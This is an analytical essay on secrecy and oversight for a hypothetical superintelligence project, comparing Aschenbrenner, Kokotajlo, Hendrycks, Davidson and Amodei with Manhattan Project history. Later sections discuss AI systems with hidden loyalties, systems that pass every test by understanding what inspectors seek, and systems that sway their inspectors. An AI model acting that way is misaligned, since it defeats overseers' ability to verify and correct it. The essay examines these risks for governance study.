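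The two sides could agree that a "yes" allows a human auditor to see the passages that caused it. That would make the verdict useful, but honest developers would sometimes have to reveal secrets because of a false alarm. A hostile inspector could exploit this by answering "yes" whenever it came across a valuable method. The two sides would therefore still need an intermediary they both trusted to receive the passages, although that person would see a few pages instead of the whole archive.

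It is hard to verify that an AI inspector has been erased after an inspection. According to Shumailov and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips can't guarantee by themselves that nothing remains in memory, so the operator has to isolate them and switch them off and on again. If both sides watch this happen, they have better evidence that the AI has forgotten what it saw than any human inspector could give about themselves.

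## Arguments over a secret superintelligence project

Accountability and secrecy would conflict most if one project were about to build a superintelligence, or had just built one. Rivals would have more reason than ever to steal its methods, and everyone else more reason to ask what it was doing. Writers disagree about how much such a project should reveal, and to whom. Much of the disagreement is over facts, such as whether anyone can keep these secrets and what rivals would do if they knew how far ahead the leader was.

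### The case for locking the project down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024). He expects better methods to make each unit of computing power about three times as effective every year, so a two-year lead in methods would be worth roughly ten times as much computing power. He estimates that American export controls make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, so leaking one year's improvements in methods would cancel the controls' effect.

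He thinks developers can protect these secrets, because only dozens of people need to know the important details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms already keep strategies secret that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he believes that resisting a determined state would require government help. Data centres would have no outside connection, researchers would work in secure rooms with less freedom to leave, and anyone who leaked would risk prison.

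Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner values a lead because it gives the leader time to be careful, and he thinks one or two years would leave a reasonable margin. His worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before it starts to design its successors. Even a country that had been far behind could then use the model to design successors of its own.

Aschenbrenner also uses history to argue for secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. A German physicist then made a faulty measurement that seemed to rule graphite out, and the German project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says doomed the German bomb. Historians have questioned this story because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but German army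 officials still thought that pure enough graphite would cost too much.

He predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers stayed close behind, but the known reasons are their own research and, according to OpenAI, distillation. Guards and background checks stop neither, so security can protect only part of a developer's lead.

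Security measures also slow work down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are far from able to resist state hackers, but warns that strong enough measures would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else. Aschenbrenner replies that working at 90 per cent speed is better than having everything stolen. Two years of work would take about 27 months at that speed, but four years at half speed, which would use up a two-year lead.

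The hardware would need protection as well as the staff. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project built from existing parts could contain components that China had tampered with. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years.

In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, a short forum post, Jordan raises a more unusual objection, that better security might speed up the race. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by training one. This seems a doubtful guide to policy, because companies have kept investing even though rivals catch up within months. Theft would therefore have to be extremely quick and easy to discourage them.

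### The case for letting outsiders in

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) worries more about what the project could hide from its own country. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task. He guesses that developers typically have a new capability three to nine months before they announce it. He expects this gap to grow because AI systems will do more of the research and fewer people will need to know.

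In a secret project, a few dozen employees would judge whether the system was safe. Company leaders and a few White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. If an employee went public, a president who already supported the project would consider them a traitor.

Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would most likely produce a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended, while the people in charge believe the goals match. If the system did have the intended goals, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. They might fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask the system how to avoid it.

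He once thought openness would start a dangerous race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and Chinese spies to find out what is happening. Under his compromise, the company would keep the weights away from terrorists but tell the public what its newest systems can do. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish its argument for why the system was safe, and employees could criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

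The extra researchers could make flaws much more likely to be found. If each person who studies the system has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw, 40 insiders have a 33 per cent chance of finding it between them, while 10,000 outsiders will almost certainly find it. But the outsiders won't find it either if it leaves no sign that a human could recognise.

Kokotajlo's premise about rivals is more convincing for China than for other American companies. Those companies have no spy agencies, and the published scores would show them what was possible. Ten thousand accounts would also produce a lot of text for distillation. He accepts that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but expects project leaders to exaggerate the harm.

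A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that such a hidden leap is likely, because it would require a sudden jump rather than steady acceleration, and because competition should be intense. Competition does push companies to sell what they have, but METR's review in early 2026 covered models that four companies were using only internally, so some delay between building and selling is normal.

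*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines deliberate seizures of power. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse to stop the attempt. AI systems that can do their jobs remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal to themselves, someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities for its own use.

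Secrecy makes each of these easier, because outsiders can't object to a system they don't know about. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent bodies to know what the systems can do and how people are using them. They also want good protection against theft and tampering, so they share some of Aschenbrenner's concerns. The conflict is over staff, because dividing employees into small groups, monitoring them and threatening them with prison would hinder spies but also make it harder for employees to notice and report a plot.

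### What rivals can see

Aschenbrenner treats a long lead as a source of safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival states to attack a project that is building such a lead, because the leader could dominate them if the project succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of the system. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

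A rival could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a leader couldn't prevent all of this. Satellites can see a huge data centre, and putting one underground could make construction take three to five times as long. At most companies, one unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in iPhones would be enough to let a rival spy. Training runs are also unpredictable, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure.

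Each side can demand inspections because each can threaten sabotage. Rivals could then leave ordinary AI services alone and focus their scrutiny on projects that might give one country control over the rest. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site keeps to the agreed limits.

An inspection could prevent an attack by reducing a rival's suspicion that the project is a bid for dominance. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the project came to dominate it, and 10 if it attacked. Attacking is then worthwhile if the rival thinks the chance of such a bid is above 10 per cent. If the rival puts the chance at 20 per cent after seeing satellite pictures, and an inspection lowers its estimate to 5, the inspection prevents an attack. But if the project really is a bid for dominance, the inspection raises the estimate to nearly 100. A government determined to win therefore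 has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off for weapons.

The rival also has to recognise the danger in time. It can count the leader's buildings and estimate their electricity use, but neither would reveal a discovery that made the same chips ten times as effective. A cautious rival has to assume more about the leader's methods when they are better hidden.

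### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

Amodei wants developers to be open with evaluators but not with rival states. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that companies in democracies accept embedded evaluators and agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The evaluators come first in his plan because no company could verify without them that another had slowed down.

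He doesn't want China to use the delay to get ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. The plan would use part of that lead for safety, so the lead has to be real and the democracies have to know roughly how long it is.

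In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that laws include speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over AI research entirely. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. His position combines accountability at home with a barrier abroad. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already noted this combination in his June essay.

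In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities count as a lead, how large it must be and how China would react. He also asks why Americans would still control a system powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Amodei himself warns that developers could lose control of such systems, so a lead alone can't make the country safe.

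In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will get other companies to adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz answers that such a company's pursuit of superintelligence also encourages others to race, and that a company in second place can set a good example too.

The governments that would have to agree to the plan were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and shut China out. Later in September the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful after an accident, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is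 building.

| Position | What outsiders should learn | What should stay secret | Premise it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Very little | Methods and weights | Good security can preserve a lead of a year or more |
| Kokotajlo | The public learns what systems can do and why the company thinks they are safe; researchers can test them | Weights | Rival states will find out anyway |
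| Davidson and colleagues | Several independent bodies learn what systems can do and who uses them | Weights | A small group needs exclusive access to seize power |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival states learn whether a site keeps to agreed limits | Code and classified material | Rivals can sabotage any project they fear |
| Amodei | Evaluators see training and safeguards | Methods and weights, especially from authoritarian states | Democracies can slow down without losing their lead |

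### The Smyth Report

The American atomic project is the precedent these writers mention most. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released the physicist Henry Smyth's account of the project. In his preface, Smyth wrote that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to decide it wisely. The report also showed thousands of scientists what they could now discuss.

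General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his adviser Richard Tolman had given Smyth a rule for what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project, or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be safe to release for at least one of these reasons:

- competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
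- a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a college laboratory within a year.

Under the last condition, secrecy ends once rivals could discover the secret for themselves. An AI developer could use the same test, but ask what rivals could discover with a given number of researchers and chips instead of a college laboratory.

Smyth left out how the plutonium bomb's explosives compressed its core, and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Soviet readers still learned from his report which ways of making bomb material had worked. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies of a translation. The Army's first version included a sentence about an unexpected "poisoning" effect that had nearly stopped the big reactors from running. The editors removed it from the later American edition, but the Soviet translation included it. Somebody had evidently compared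 the two versions and realized from the deletion that the sentence was important.

Soviet spies had already supplied far more detail, including a description of the plutonium bomb. The report therefore probably harmed the United States little compared with the espionage, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But the public got the facts only after the Army had used the weapon twice. A report on a superintelligence that came equally late would be no help to anyone who wanted a say in whether to build it.

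### A committee that could see the secrets

Kokotajlo says the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A few congressional leaders did know about it from 1944, because the Army needed their help to get the money approved without debate. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation into war spending, agreed not to look into the project's factories. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

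The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the programme to a civilian commission and created a committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This gave Congress much stronger oversight than it had during the war, and over the years the committee's members and staff acquired real expertise.

People with access to the secrets still took sides. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, while the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to approve one. The committee also promoted the nuclear power industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Voters found it hard to judge the committee's work because many of its hearings were secret. Even McMahon complained early in 1949 that legislators didn't know how many atomic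 weapons the country had.

The committee was also the source of a serious leak. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington, and investigators never found them. The pages came from a secret history that the committee's staff had written to support its case against the commission.

### The break with Britain

Britain had studied the bomb before the American project began, and during the war it sent scientists to work at Los Alamos. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. But the promise was secret, and after Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy because someone had misfiled it.

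Congress didn't know about the wartime agreements when it passed the 1946 Act, which effectively ended the sharing of atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. The recent arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had made legislators more suspicious. McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the law if it had seen the agreement.

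In January 1947 six British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, and they hid the cost from Parliament. Veterans of Los Alamos led the design, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

The law delayed an ally by a few years and gave it a strong reason to build its own weapons. An allied government that depends on another country's AI might likewise try to build its own if it suddenly lost access. The episode also shows that secrecy within a government can harm its relations with allies, since Congress couldn't honour a promise it didn't know about.

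### Where the atomic comparison fails

Stolen nuclear designs, such as those for Khan's centrifuges, took years to turn into weapons. The Soviet Union had excellent spies and still didn't test a bomb until August 1949. A stolen AI method can be put to use much sooner, so Groves's one-year rule might be too generous for AI.

Physicists also understood the bomb better than anyone understands a large AI model. Before the first test, they calculated whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would accept a risk of at most three in a million, and the calculations put it below that. Kokotajlo points out that no laws like those of physics predict what goals a model will have after training, and that researchers can't yet measure those goals reliably afterwards. A small secret group could check the atmosphere calculation,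 but a group building a superintelligence in secret would have no equivalent calculation to check.

In other ways, an AI project is easier to watch. Companies sell earlier versions of their systems, so outsiders can study these long before a superintelligence exists. In 1943, outsiders had no early version of the atomic bomb to study. But unlike a bomb or any other secret technology, a superintelligence could help design a better version of itself and influence the people who inspect it.

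### Whether people could understand what they saw

An inspector can check some of a superintelligence's work without being as clever as the system. Mathematicians can spend years finding a proof that takes an afternoon to check, and engineers can test a new battery without knowing how it was invented. A superintelligence could therefore give convincing evidence for some claims, particularly those that people can test quickly and safely.

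Advice about policy is much harder to check, because the results may take years to appear. Kokotajlo imagines a system whose research leads to a conclusion officials find absurd or politically inconvenient. They could accept it, or retrain the system until it gives a different answer. If the overseers can't follow the reasoning, they can't tell whether retraining would correct a mistake or suppress the truth. Publishing the reasoning lets more people try to follow it, though it's possible that none of them will be able to.

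Speed would also make inspection harder. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a project in which AI systems do all the research and compress ten years of progress into one year. Such a project would make about seven months of ordinary progress during a three-week inspection. Unless the inspectors could pause the project, their report would describe a system it had already replaced. Inspectors who used AI systems to keep up would have to trust those systems.

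### Evidence from a system that can fool a test

A test is informative only if a dangerous system is less likely to pass than a safe one. Suppose half of such systems are safe, and a safe one always passes. The table shows how likely a system that passes is to be safe.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance that a system that passed is safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
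| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the test teaches the inspectors nothing. Even a long series of tests may teach them nothing if the system understands what they are looking for, because it can use that understanding to pass every test. A very able system could also persuade the inspectors that a worrying result was harmless. The inspectors usually don't know which row applies, so they can't tell how much evidence a pass provides.

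Evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour is more reliable. Inspectors can count the chips, find out who is allowed to give the system instructions, and examine records that the project locked before the system could alter them. They can also study weaker predecessors. Amodei says current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that researchers can't repeatedly test the later stages of fast AI-led research without risking disaster, so some conclusions about the final system will have to be based on experience with earlier ones.

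### A leader far ahead, and its promises

A leading developer needs less secrecy as its lead grows. Suppose publishing its systems' capabilities and its safety research helps rivals catch up by three months. A project that is four months ahead loses most of its lead, but one that is two years ahead still has 21 months. The second project would still have to guard its weights, since their theft could wipe out even a two-year lead at once. But it would have little competitive reason to hide what its systems can do, what goals it has given them or who controls them.

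Such a leader might still hide its strength, for fear of sabotage, until rivals could no longer stop it. By then the leader would care less about both secrecy and outside approval.

A promise usually lasts as long as breaking it costs more than it gains. If B is the benefit of breaking the promise, L the penalty others can impose and p the chance that they find out, the leader has a selfish reason to keep its word when

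pL ≥ B

With B at 10 and L at 40, inspectors need to catch at least a quarter of violations to deter them. If the leader becomes so powerful that others can impose a penalty of only 8, even perfect inspection won't be enough. Verification raises p, but a superintelligence could reduce L by making its owner independent of courts, customers, staff and allies. Britain could prove what Roosevelt had promised but couldn't make Congress honour it, although it could still build its own bomb. A country cut off by the owner of a superintelligence might not be able to build its own.

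Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it couldn't do so safely, but only Anthropic would decide whether that point had come. A leader that wants others to rely on its promises would have to give up some control while those others can still enforce them. For example, several parties might have to approve each large training run, or an ally might host some of the chips. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, though whoever controls the training could try to remove that refusal. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that rival states control jointly. The states would have to install these switches while the project still needed the data centres they shut down.
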